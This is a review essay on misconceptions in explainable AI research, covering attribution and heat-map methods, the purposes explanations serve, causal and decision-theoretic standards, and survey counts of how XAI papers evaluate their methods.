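# Misconceptions in explainable AI research: unclear purposes, persuasive heat maps and assumptions about learned concepts

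## Background: explanation methods and the complaints made about them

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on methods that show people why a machine-learning model produces its outputs. The field grew quickly after 2016, and so did criticism from its own researchers. The critics say that researchers propose methods without stating their purpose, promote them with attractive coloured pictures and weak benchmarks, and assume without evidence that neural networks learn the concepts people use. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (Freiesleben and König, 2023) lists these complaints as eight misconceptions.

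Most explanation methods deal with classifiers. An image classifier receives a grid of pixel values and returns a score for each category on a fixed list, and the category with the highest score is its prediction. To compute the scores, each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of weights, adds a constant, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result on. During training, a program adjusts the weights over many labelled examples until the scores mostly agree with the labels. Nobody chooses the individual weights, and there are too many for anyone to work out the reason for a prediction by reading them.

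Rudin (2018) points out in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that a model can be called a black box either because it is too complicated for any human to understand or because its owner keeps it secret. Deep networks are black boxes because of their complexity, whereas COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate the risk of a new arrest, is one because it is proprietary. Publishing the formula might make COMPAS much easier to understand, but publishing a deep network's weights explains almost nothing.

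One option is to build a model that people can read. Rudin's example is a list of three if-then rules about age and past crimes, which an algorithm extracted from data and which predicts new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS. The other option is to train whatever model works best and compute an explanation afterwards, called a post-hoc explanation. Lipton (2016) observed in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that this approach preserves all of the model's predictive performance. However, the explanation is then separate from the model and may not match it.

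Rudin illustrates the danger with a model that predicts new arrests from age and criminal history but not race. Both inputs correlate with race in the data, so a second model that uses race could reproduce most of the predictions. Its explanation ("arrest predicted because the person is black") would fit the outputs but misdescribe how the first model computed them. Researchers use "faithfulness" for how well an explanation matches what the model actually computes, and "plausibility" for how convincing it looks to a person. An explanation can be very plausible without being faithful at all.

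### Four families of methods

Attribution methods give each input feature (a pixel, a word, a patient's age) a number for its share in the output. Displaying these numbers as colours over an image produces a heat map, or saliency map. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) presented an early and influential version for deep networks, the class saliency map.

Surrogate methods replace the complicated model with a simple one that behaves similarly. The best known is LIME, which *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) designed to work with any classifier. LIME generates many variations of an input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the predictions. The linear model's coefficients serve as the explanation, and they hold only near that input. SHAP uses cooperative game theory. It treats the features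 as players who join a game one at a time in random order, and a feature's score is the average change in the output when it joins. The number of evaluations needed to calculate the scores exactly doubles with every added feature, so in practice programs approximate them. One common version does this by fitting a weighted linear model, much as LIME does. SHAP also needs a convention for what the model receives in place of a feature that has not yet joined.

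A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, a bank might tell a customer that the model would have approved her loan if her income had been 3,000 euros higher. Such a statement can be exactly true of the model but reveal very little about how it works.

Researchers use the remaining family of methods to search a network's units (single neurons or channels) for concepts such as "wing" or "wheel". In activation maximisation, a program alters an image step by step to make a chosen unit respond as strongly as possible, and the researcher then inspects the image for something recognisable. In network dissection, the researcher starts with images with labelled concepts and looks for units that respond where a given concept appears.

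### How a heat map gets its numbers

Write $f(x)$ for the score of the class in question and $x_1, \dots, x_d$ for the input features. The simplest map is the gradient:

$$g_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

This is the rate at which the score changes when feature $i$ changes a little. For a colour picture, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, Simonyan and his co-authors take the largest absolute value among a pixel's three colour channels. A common variant multiplies the gradient by the feature's own value:

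$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Both formulas use the gradient at a single point, and this can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function of one variable that climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 from there on. At $x = 2$ the function is flat, so the gradient is zero and the feature gets no credit, although the output would be 0 without it. Their remedy, integrated gradients, requires a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for "this feature is absent". One walks in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input and averages the gradient along the way:

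$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the flat example, with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the walk and 0 on the second. Multiplying the average gradient, ½, by the distance, 2, gives the feature a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. The scores always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property known as completeness. In practice, a program approximates the integral with about 20 to 300 gradient computations.

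Completeness is a fairly weak guarantee. It is a single equation with one unknown per feature, and Wang and colleagues note that such a system has infinitely many solutions. To single one out, Sundararajan and colleagues add further conditions, including that two interchangeable features with equal values should get equal scores. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four new sets of conditions, each of which only integrated gradients satisfies within a certain class of methods. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could think of no empirical test that would distinguish a bad attribution method from a misbehaving model or from the side effects of altering the image.

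Much depends on the choice of formula. Suppose a lender scores applicants by $f = 2a - b$, where $a$ is years in the current job and $b$ is the number of missed payments. An applicant with $a = 1$ and $b = 4$ scores −2.

| Method | Score for *a* | Score for *b* | Larger | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | −1 | *a* | Which input moves the score more, per unit of change? |
| Gradient times input | 2 | −4 | *b* | How large is each term in this applicant's total? |
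| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 2 | −4 | *b* | What separates this applicant from a blank record? |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 4) | 2 | 0 | *a* | What separates this applicant from someone with four missed payments and no time in the job? |

Every row is correct and the whole model is visible, but the rows differ because they answer different questions. An applicant who hopes to do better next year needs the gradient. One who wants to know why her score is below zero needs the second or third row, where the missed payments dominate. The gradient ranking also depends on units. If time in the job is measured in months, it counts for one sixth of a point per month, and $b$ moves to the top. Attributions can also differ when features interact. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) apply integrated gradients to the product of two features, both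 equal to 1. They calculate that the method splits the credit evenly from baseline (0, 0) but gives all of it to the second feature from baseline (1, 0). They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that authors should report these along with the map.

For images, the usual baseline is a black picture, which Sundararajan and colleagues recommend because the network's score for it is close to zero. But $x_i - x_i'$ is then zero wherever the input image is black, so a black pixel gets no credit, however much the prediction depends on its being black.

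Many of the heat maps in published papers come from another method, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016). Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer of an image network, whose output is a stack of small grids. Each grid, or channel, records where in the picture some pattern appears. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell in a grid and averages these gradients to get the channel's weight. It then multiplies each grid by its weight, adds the grids together and sets negative totals to zero. In the networks its inventors used, the result is a map of 14 by 14 cells, which software stretches over the photograph as a soft coloured patch. The patch shows roughly which part of the picture mattered to the class score, but not what the network computed from that part. Selvaraju and colleagues said they wanted to build trust in intelligent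 systems, a motive that critics soon questioned.

### The early critics

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the field's momentum to two events in 2016. DARPA, the American defence research agency, started a programme on explainable AI, and the European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation, which many people read as granting a right to an explanation of automated decisions. By 2024, a Google Scholar search for "explainable AI" by Wang and colleagues returned more than 200,000 results.

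Lipton presented his critique at a workshop in 2016 and published a magazine version in 2018. He found that papers called models interpretable without defining the term, and that their reasons for wanting interpretability varied and sometimes conflicted. His best example is trust, which could just mean confidence that a model performs well. In that case, demonstrating the model's accuracy is enough and an explanation adds nothing, so anyone who asks for more must have something else in mind and should say what it is. Lipton asked researchers who propose post-hoc methods to state a clear objective and show evidence that the method meets it. He also warned that a method tuned to please people may produce plausible but misleading explanations, and compared this with college admissions, where officials have cited "leadership" to justify decisions that hid racial discrimination.

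Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) wrote in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that researchers largely relied on "you'll know it when you see it" to judge interpretability. They considered human judgement a reasonable first check, but it gives no way to compare methods. They proposed three kinds of test. In the first, experts do their real task with the explanation, as when doctors make diagnoses. In the second, lay people do a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output from the explanation. In the third, researchers compute a formal stand-in for quality, such as the number of terms in a rule, without testing people. This third kind is most defensible once experiments with people have validated that kind of model or explanation.

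In a 2019 journal paper, Rudin went further and advised against using post-hoc explanations when the stakes are high. She disputes the common belief that readable models must be less accurate, at least for data with meaningful features. She also shows two heat maps for the same photograph of a dog, in which the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the evidence for "transverse flute". Papers usually print only the map for the correct label, so readers never see the comparison that would make them suspicious. One example can't establish how common the problem is, but it does show why readers should ask for the maps for other labels.

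A year later the emphasis had shifted from definitions to research practice. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) credits Lipton, and Doshi-Velez and Kim, with clarifying aims. It uses case studies of methods later found to have technical flaws to examine why researchers had not caught those flaws earlier.

### Eight misconceptions

Freiesleben and König draw on all of these critics except the 2020 paper, and say openly that much of their list is not new. They repeat the points because, in their view, parts of the field still ignore them. In their numbering, three of the mistaken beliefs concern purposes and how to define them:

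- (1) An explanation method needs no purpose.
- (2) A single best technique can serve every purpose.
- (6) Every paper on explanation needs a study with human participants.

Four concern heat maps, benchmarks and the way methods probe a model:

- (3) A benchmark can do without a ground truth, that is, a known correct answer.
- (4) Explanations should be the ones people find intuitive.
- (7) A method is wrong if someone can trick it into a misleading explanation.
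- (8) It is harmless to query a model with inputs unlike anything in its training data.

The last concerns what networks learn:

- (5) Deep networks, without anyone forcing them to, learn the concepts humans use.

The critics disagree with one another. On point 7, Freiesleben and König come close to contradicting Rudin. She argues that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because a perfectly faithful one would equal the model and make the model unnecessary. They reply that a simple description of a complicated thing leaves most of it out by design, and that the mistake is to read more into the description than it contains. They also question whether trust should be a goal for explanations, whereas Afroogh and colleagues, a group of about fifty authors, accept users' trust as the field's main goal, judge that the field has failed to reach it, and call for a change of direction.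 That a group of this size was still making the case in 2026 suggests that the dispute is far from over, though it doesn't show that any particular complaint is true.

*Dear XAI Community* is an opinion paper that deliberately names no offending papers, describing the faults as "elephants in the room". This is courteous, but it means readers can't check phrases like "many papers" or "big parts of our field". Some of the paper's eight points cite experiments, especially the one on concepts, but it gives no counts to support its claims about how researchers behave.

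Different complaints call for different evidence. Whether an explanation needs a purpose is a conceptual question, but a survey can establish what share of papers state one. Mathematicians can prove what an importance score can reveal about any model that meets their assumptions. Experimenters can use the same method to produce heat maps for a trained network and for an untrained control with random weights (some maps barely change), or plant a known answer in the data and score the maps against it. They can also give people explanations and measure whether their decisions improve or only their confidence. Engineers have found real faults with the help of explanations, which is evidence in favour of the methods, although these successes don't show how often the methods fail. To study learned concepts, researchers record what makes a unit respond and then switch the unit off (ablation) to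 see what the output loses. They can also check whether the things a network represents as similar are the things people judge to be similar.

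## Conceptual argument: what an explanation is for

Suppose a researcher claims that a new attribution method explains image classifiers better than older ones. To check this, a reader has to know what makes an explanation better. The field has no accepted definition of "explanation", and the method's formula can't provide one, since a program may compute the formula correctly and still produce numbers that nobody can use. Freiesleben and König argue that without such a definition, only a purpose can connect a method's output to the real world. They use "purpose" to mean a goal that people have in mind when they ask for an explanation.

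A method's purpose determines how to test it. If a method is for debugging, researchers can study whether it helps developers debug their models. If it is for learning how some process in the world produced the data, they can simulate a process with known properties and see how closely the method recovers them. Researchers can also compare methods that share a purpose on the same measure. Freiesleben and König ask for at least one purpose per method and advise researchers who can't think of any to abandon the method. Of the eight misconceptions they describe, they consider the belief in purpose-free explanations the most important.

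A dispute about language models shows how hard it is to judge an explanation method without knowing what the explanation is for. Many of these models contain attention weights, numbers that control how strongly the network draws on each word of the input. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) reproduces an example in which a model has to say where Sandra is, and the largest weight falls on "garden", the place she went to. Researchers began to present such weights as explanations. In 2019 Jain and Wallace reported that the weights mostly disagreed with other measures of importance. They also reported that they could often shift weight to irrelevant words with almost no effect on the answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that changing the weights separately for each input did not show that a whole trained model could behave this way. When they trained a model to do so,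 its weights stayed closer to the originals than Jain and Wallace's altered weights had. Other researchers then found that attention worked better as an explanation on some language tasks than on others.

Each of these tests measured a different property, and the idea that a large weight means an important word was too vague to determine which property mattered. Chaszczewicz finds the same sequence in research on heat maps and on networks that process graphs. A simple demonstration is followed by tests that cast doubt on the method, then by further tests that contradict one another. She concludes that none of these methods gives reliable explanations independent of the task.

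One objection is that researchers may pursue knowledge for its own sake. Freiesleben and König answer that this would be fine if people agreed on what explainability is, but they don't. Their answer is mostly right, though "only a purpose" is a little too strong. They accept that if two programs estimate the same well-defined quantity, such as integrated gradients from a given baseline, researchers can compare their speed and accuracy without asking what the number is for. However, this comparison shows only which program computes the quantity better. The argument still holds for the separate question of whether the quantity explains anything.

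### What explains what

Philosophers call the thing to be explained the explanandum and the thing said to explain it the explanans. Freiesleben and König think much confusion in the field arises because papers leave the explanandum unclear. It could be the model's prediction, the real outcome it is meant to predict, or some element inside the model. The explanans could be the model's inputs, the real-world variables that those inputs record, some or all of the data, or elements inside the model. An author should also state how the two are linked. A mere association is easier to establish, but people usually want to know whether the explanans makes a difference to the explanandum.

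*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) similarly notes that people ask for explanations of something specific, such as a single decision, an event, a trained model or a whole application. The most consequential mistake is to confuse explaining a prediction with explaining the real outcome. Rudin notes that an "explanation" of a black box refers to how the model works, not how the world works.

Afroogh and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that predicts loan defaults and uses age only to clean up another variable. A simplified version shows how this works. Let $z$ be a person's ability to repay, and let $w$ be an effect of age that has nothing to do with repayment. The lender observes $x_1 = z + w$, a financial record that age has distorted, and $x_2 = w$, the age effect itself. The best model is

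$$f = x_1 - x_2 = z$$

The model's gradient is 1 for the financial record and −1 for age, so a heat map would show the two as equally important. This correctly explains the prediction, because the model does use age. But age is unrelated to repayment here, so it would be wrong to conclude from the map that older people are worse borrowers. Statisticians call age ($x_2$) a suppressor variable in this case. A method that highlights it is useful for explaining the prediction but misleading for explaining the default.

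### When purposes conflict

Different purposes can require different explanations, even when the model and the thing being explained are the same. Freiesleben and König show this with counterfactual explanations, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell originally recommended for understanding a decision, contesting it, and finding out how to get a better one (known as recourse).

A bank might refuse a 58-year-old woman a loan, and a program might find that the bank's model would have approved her if she had either earned 3,000 euros more or been ten years younger. If she wants recourse, the counterfactual about age is useless because she can't become younger, so a program designed for recourse should exclude age. But if she suspects discrimination, she needs the counterfactual about age, which that program would leave out. If she wants to understand the model, Freiesleben and König doubt that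 counterfactuals are the right tool at all, because they give so little insight into it.

The bank could print both statements and label each by its use. This would resolve the conflict in this case, but only because someone had already distinguished the two purposes. Freiesleben and König say that purposes are generally in conflict. One example can't establish that, but this one does refute the idea that researchers only need to find the best technique and settings, because whether to hold age fixed is a setting, and neither choice is best for both uses.

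### Explaining a decision and justifying it

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes an explanation from a justification, which gives reasons why a decision is good but does not necessarily describe how anyone reached it. People asked for an explanation often give a justification instead. Afroogh and colleagues mention someone who says he chose a seat for its comfort or the lighting, which may be good reasons, when the real cause was which hand he favours.

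An explanation can also give causes without giving reasons. According to a summary by Pedeferri (2021), Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) argues that a complete account of how an input activated a path through a neural network need not contain anything that would count as a reason for the output. Krishnan compares it to asking someone why they gave an answer and hearing how their neurons fired.

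Freiesleben and König want explanations to give the actual reasons for a model's output, and they think much of the field produces justifications instead. Their clearest example is a program that "explains" a prediction with no access to the model except that one prediction. Such a program can only work out what a sensible reason would have been. Researchers who rank explanations by how much people like them run a similar risk, because people will often prefer a good reason for the output to the true one. Freiesleben and König answer the objection that humans rationalise too by saying that this is no reason to hold XAI to the same low standard.

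The same argument counts against "building trust" as a goal. An explanation should give people grounds for deciding whether to trust a model, so a good explanation of a bad model will reduce their trust. A developer who selects methods by how much they increase trust would therefore prefer those that conceal faults. Even if experiments find that explanations increase trust, the increase is a success only if the model deserves it.

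*The Case Against Explainability* (2023) questions a different purpose, borrowed from law and public administration. Officials who have to give reasons decide more slowly and expect their colleagues to judge them, which can make their decisions better and fairer. A prediction algorithm makes no use of the explanation that another program generates for it, so a duty to explain can't improve its decisions in this way. The paper allows that the duty might affect the people who design and deploy the model, but probably only slightly. The argument seems sound, but it rules out only this purpose. A refused applicant can still use a faithful explanation to contest the decision.

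### Would something else do the job?

Krishnan accepts that explanations are means to ends, but draws a more radical conclusion. According to Pedeferri, she holds that "interpretability" and related concepts are poorly defined, that people want them to serve other goals such as fairness, and that it would be better to pursue those goals directly with whatever tools work. This is clearly right for some goals. A regulator who wants to know whether a lender refuses women more often than comparable men can compare refusal rates, and a heat map would add little. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote takes a related approach to medicine. He considers a model's opacity a problem insofar as it might undermine two purposes: making sure that the model works beyond the data it was built on, and getting good decisions from clinicians and machines together. He compares XAI with two other ways to deal with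 opacity, one of which is to build readable models from the start.

For other goals, explanation has no obvious substitute. An applicant can't learn from refusal rates whether her age counted against her, and a developer can't learn from them which part of a faulty model to repair. Krishnan does not claim otherwise, and says that her paper makes no decisive case for abandoning the concepts. Her argument is best read as an extra requirement that anyone proposing a method, after naming its purpose, should compare it with ways of achieving that purpose without explanation.

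Afroogh and colleagues, writing in February 2026, do want to replace explanations, at least those meant to give end users trust in complex models. They consider the project paradoxical in two ways. One paradox is that a faithful account of a large network is too complicated for most users, while an account simple enough for them misrepresents the network. The other concerns proxy models, or surrogates, such as the one LIME fits, and proceeds as follows:

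1. Call the black box $M_1$ and the proxy $M_2$.
2. If $M_2$ matches $M_1$ completely and faithfully, then $M_1$ was understandable all along and nobody needed a separate explanation.
3. If it does not, the relationship between $M_2$ and $M_1$ is itself obscure, and it takes a third model $M_3$ to explain it.
4. The same choice arises for $M_3$, so the explanations either make themselves unnecessary or continue forever.

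Step 3 is the weak one. The statement that the refused applicant would have been approved with 3,000 euros more is a very incomplete description of the model, but anyone with access can confirm it by running the model once more, without needing an $M_3$. Likewise, one can measure how often a proxy agrees with the original on inputs of the relevant kind, and whether the agreement is good enough depends on what the proxy is for. The argument doesn't apply to gradients, because they are properties of $M_1$. The first paradox similarly assumes that an explanation has to cover the whole model or else mislead, but it does identify a real difficulty for anyone who promises lay users a general understanding of a large network.

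Afroogh and colleagues recommend verification in place of explanation. Domain experts would test and certify a system's outputs, and the public would rely on the experts, much as patients take acetaminophen, which has been used safely for over a century although nobody fully understands how it works. This is a good answer for someone who only needs to know whether to rely on a system. It is less helpful to someone with a complaint about a single decision. Experts who must approve a recommendation before the outcome is known, as with a ten-year loan, also need some grounds for approving it. Afroogh and colleagues still support analyzing models for debugging and safety work, which they call "model-centered interpretability". Much of what they reject is therefore the use of explanations to build user trust, a purpose that Freiesleben and König also doubt.

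### A causal model as the missing standard

Amir-Hossein Karimi is one of the authors of that paper. In March 2026 he published a more hopeful argument of his own. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, denies that explanations lack a ground truth. He thinks it exists and is hard to reach: it is the true causal model of the system in question. Such a model has an equation for each variable,

$$V = f_V(\mathrm{pa}(V),\, U_V)$$

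where $\mathrm{pa}(V)$ stands for the direct causes of $V$ and $U_V$ for influences from outside the model. It also specifies how likely the various outside influences are. With all this in hand, one can calculate how often late payers default, what would happen if a bank raised everyone's credit limit, and whether a particular person would have defaulted with a higher income. For the last of these, one infers the person's circumstances $U$ from what actually happened, changes the income, and recomputes the rest.

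The recourse example shows why causes matter. Suppose the applicant gets her extra 3,000 euros by changing employers. Her years in her current job drop to zero, and a model that also counts those years may refuse her again. The counterfactual was true of the model, but it ignored a real-world causal link between two of its inputs.

Karimi sorts the questions people ask of XAI into six types, two each about data, models and decisions, and presents two theorems. The true causal model is sufficient to answer all six accurately and completely, and it is necessary because any model that differs from it gets at least one wrong. Both results are weaker than they sound. Sufficiency follows almost immediately from his definition of an accurate and complete answer as one that matches what the true causal model predicts. Necessity rests on the assumption that any two different causal models give different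 answers to at least one of the six questions, which is close to the conclusion. Karimi defends the theorems as defining an ideal, comparable to the best possible classifier in statistics, which usually can't be built but makes clear what everyone is approximating.

That is a reasonable use for them. But somebody with a single purpose usually has a single question, and the necessity theorem doesn't imply that an imperfect model will answer that question wrongly. Karimi concedes that the causal grounding required depends on the stakeholder's objective, and that correlations may be enough for spotting patterns or biases. He also concedes that causal models are very hard to infer. Hidden common causes can create false links, the amount of data required can grow exponentially with the number of variables, and several causal graphs often fit the same observations.

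The exact causal model of a trained network is available, since it is the network's own computation, but it has billions of parts and is useless to a human reader. Someone has to group the parts into a few meaningful variables, and Karimi accepts that no single grouping is correct for everyone. The causal model therefore supplies a standard of correctness only after a purpose has determined the question and the level of detail. Some explanations may also not be causal. *Mathematical decisions and non-causal elements of explainable AI* (2019) observes that earlier authors had excluded non-causal explanations as out of scope.

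### Putting a number on a purpose

If a purpose is to serve as a standard, it has to yield a measurement. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, provide one for purposes that involve a decision. They describe the decision by an unknown state of the world $s$, an action $a$, and a payoff $u(a, s)$. The expected payoff of an ideal decision-maker who sees information $V$, and the payoff of one who knows only the base rates, are

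$$R_V = \mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}\big[u(a,s) \mid V = v\big]\Big], \qquad R_\varnothing = \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[u(a,s)\big]$$

With $X$ for the features of the case, the difference $R_X - R_\varnothing$ is what perfect use of the features would add. Guo and colleagues call it the theoretic value of explanation. The behavioural value is the change in the average payoff of real people when they receive the explanation:

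$$\Delta_{\text{behavioural}} = B_{\text{with}} - B_{\text{without}}$$

Their running example is a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy has a utility of 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, while doing nothing has a fixed utility, say 0.5. To add some invented numbers, suppose half of all patients have a shadow on their scan. The disease is present in 70% of patients with a shadow and 10% of those without one, or 40% overall.

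| Information used | Patients who get a biopsy | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | None | 0.50 |
| Perfect reading of the scan | All with a shadow | 0.60 |
| The doctor's own reading | Half of those with a shadow | 0.55 |
| Own reading plus heat map A | 80% of those with a shadow | 0.58 |
| Own reading plus heat map B | 80% of those with a shadow, 20% of those without | 0.54 |

No explanation can take the doctor above 0.60. Map A is worth 0.03. Map B helps her find just as many shadows but also leads her to order needless biopsies, so its value is −0.01. The result also depends on the payoffs. If doing nothing had a payoff of 0.8, even a shadow would not justify a biopsy, so the scan and any explanation of it would be worth nothing to an ideal doctor. Choosing the payoffs is a judgement about what matters. Where people disagree, Guo and colleagues suggest calculating the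 worst case over a range of payoffs.

They also prove that an ideal decision-maker who already has the features and the prediction gains nothing from an explanation. The program computes the explanation from these, so the explanation adds no information about the patient. Anyone who gives a doctor a heat map is therefore assuming that she does not extract everything from the scan by herself. The proof applies better to a doctor using one fixed model than to an auditor who is unsure about the model itself. Two models can compute the same answer to the same input differently, so an explanation that draws on a model's internals could give even an ideal auditor new information.

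Guo and colleagues applied the framework, with accuracy as the payoff, to two published experiments in which people classified texts with the help of an AI system. In the first, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. LIME heat maps raised their accuracy by 0.10 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.13), and similar example reviews raised it by 0.08 (0.04 to 0.11). Without explanations, participants' decisions had captured only about a fifth of the value theoretically available, which left much room for improvement. In the second, participants judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive. Four types of explanation, including some written by experts, changed accuracy by between −0.02 and 0.01. These explanations mostly contained little useful information beyond what participants' own decisions already reflected.

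Guo and colleagues say that their framework would have predicted the second result if the experimenters had first tested people without explanations. This is plausible, but they make the claim in hindsight, about two studies. A prediction published before an experiment would be much better evidence. The framework also requires a known correct answer and a payoff, which suits biopsies and fake reviews, but it is less clear what payoff to assign when the purpose of an explanation is to help someone contest a decision.

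In another condition of the hotel experiment, the heat maps highlighted words at random. These maps raised people's accuracy at spotting fake reviews by 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10), an interval that overlaps heavily with that for the LIME maps. Random highlighting contains no information about the model, so the improvement must have some other source, perhaps closer reading. The maps served their purpose even though they had no explanandum, which suggests that serving a purpose isn't enough to make something an explanation. Freiesleben and König don't rely on purpose alone. They treat what counts as an explanation as a conceptual question, separate from which explanations work well for a given person.

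## Surveys: what papers claim and what practitioners do

Freiesleben and König complain about "many papers" without counting them. Other researchers have counted such papers, and their figures support some of the complaints much better than others.

### Anecdotes and measurements

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at one of twelve large computer-science conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third of the papers offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that look reasonable and that the authors may have picked for that reason. The review found some quantitative evaluation in 58% of the papers and a study with human participants in 22%. Only 23% of those studies tested domain experts, or about one for every twenty papers reviewed.

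Examples are weak evidence because a strange-looking heat map can come from either a faulty method or an accurate method applied to a faulty model, and nobody can tell which by looking. The share of papers with only anecdotes fell over the period, while the share with measurements rose slightly. This complaint was true of a large minority of papers, but that minority was already shrinking before Freiesleben and König wrote.

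However, a quantitative evaluation can repeat the mistake it was supposed to correct by rewarding explanations for matching human expectations. Nauta and colleagues distinguish twelve properties of a good explanation and find that most papers with measurements cover only one or two. Seventy-three papers measured exactly one, often "coherence", which is agreement with what people already know or believe, and therefore a measure of plausibility.

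### What recent papers claim

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) made a more recent count for *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*. They took papers from three leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML (2023 and 2024) and ICLR (2024 and 2025). They searched the abstracts by keyword, then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to pick out the papers mainly about explaining models. Gemini then answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each of the remaining 617 papers. The questions cover what a paper claims to do, not whether it succeeds.

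According to these answers, 77% of the papers propose a new method as their main contribution. Only 11% formally define explainability or interpretability, while 56% claim to test faithfulness and 11% claim to include a user study.

The figure for definitions covers mathematical definitions alone, whereas Moshkovitz and colleagues recommend only that authors state precisely what they are explaining and to whom, in words if necessary. A paper that said "this helps developers find mislabelled training images" would follow that recommendation without counting towards the figure. None of the 20 questions is directly about whether a paper states a purpose. The closest is about concrete downstream benefits, such as debugging a model or finding a misleading correlation, and 76% of papers claim to demonstrate one. This is a generous measure because any improvement in the model's performance counts,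 but the result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that most methods at these conferences have no purpose.

Only 18% of the papers are mainly about attribution methods or heat maps, compared with 31% on concept-based explanations. About half are about models built to be readable. In some of those, the model itself is the explanation, so not all of the 44% of papers without a faithfulness test need one.

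How far can one trust a language model's coding? Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 randomly chosen answers by hand and agreed with 22 of them, or 88%. With so few checks, the 95% interval runs from roughly 70% to 96%. Suppose the model errs at the same rate $e$ in both directions. If the true share of papers with some property is $p$, the reported share will be

$$q = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p)$$

With $e = 0.12$, a reported share of 77% corresponds to a true share of 86%, and a reported 56% corresponds to 58%, so both findings probably hold. The assumption fails for user studies. Even if no paper had one, the formula would give a reported share of 12%, but the actual reported share was 11%. The model must therefore produce fewer false positives on this question than its overall error rate suggests, which is plausible because a user study is easy to spot. But 25 checks spread over 20 questions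 are too few to show which questions the errors fall on.

### How many papers test explanations on people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report a much smaller number in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. With a professional librarian, they searched the titles and abstracts in Scopus, a large database of research papers, and found 18,254 papers with terms such as "explainable AI". Of these, 253 also contained terms suggesting human evaluation. Three people scored each of the 253, set aside 16 as off topic, and found an actual human study in 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254.

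| Source | Papers counted | Share with a human study |
|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 with a keyword in the title or abstract | 0.7% |
| Suh and colleagues | 237 of these, on topic and with terms suggesting human evaluation | 54% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 mainly about explainability, at three machine-learning conferences | 11% |
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 introducing a method, at twelve conferences | 22% |

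The 0.7% and the 11% are compatible because they are shares of different sets of papers. The Scopus search would also return papers that merely run SHAP on hospital records or make an existing algorithm faster, whereas the 617 conference papers had to be mainly about explaining models.

The numerator of the 0.7% is also too small. To get into the group of 253, a paper needed a word like "human" or "user" right before one like "test", "evaluation" or "feedback" in its title or abstract. The search terms did not include "user study", the field's usual name for such an experiment. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) lists 220 papers with user studies up to July 2022, and Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) analysed 607 in *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*. Those 607 would be about 3% of the 18,254, but the searches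 differ so much that this is only a rough guide. Suh and colleagues rightly point out that even a tenfold error would raise their figure only to 7%. The true share is probably a few per cent of all papers with the keyword.

The choice of conferences seems to explain much of the gap between the 22% and the 11%, so these figures don't show that human studies have become rarer. The twelve conferences include ones on computer vision and language processing. When Moshkovitz and colleagues repeated their count on 2025 papers from two such conferences, CVPR and ACL, they found user studies in 19% and 20%, though these percentages seem to rest on only about 26 and 56 papers. Moshkovitz and colleagues also note that user studies are more common at conferences on human-computer interaction, which they did not cover.

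Many of the existing studies are poor. Of the 128 that Suh and colleagues found, 13 did not report how many people took part, and some had only two or three experts. Many asked participants little more than whether they found the output explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse alternative. *SoK* (2022), a review of explanation methods in computer security, found user studies in 14% of papers, with a median of 8 participants. Pičulin and colleagues report that most of the 607 papers they reviewed lack a comparison with a baseline or with placebo explanations. The hotel-review experiment shows why a placebo is needed, because without the random heat maps, LIME would have been credited with the whole improvement.

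### Does every paper need a human study?

Suh and colleagues call human testing the gold standard for claims of explainability. They compare an explanation to a signal, because nobody can know that either worked without checking that the recipient understood it. They add that no pharmaceutical company would distribute a drug without clinical trials, however good the biological theory behind it. They answer the objection that participants are biased and hard to recruit by saying that the datasets used to test accuracy have the same faults, and researchers use them anyway.

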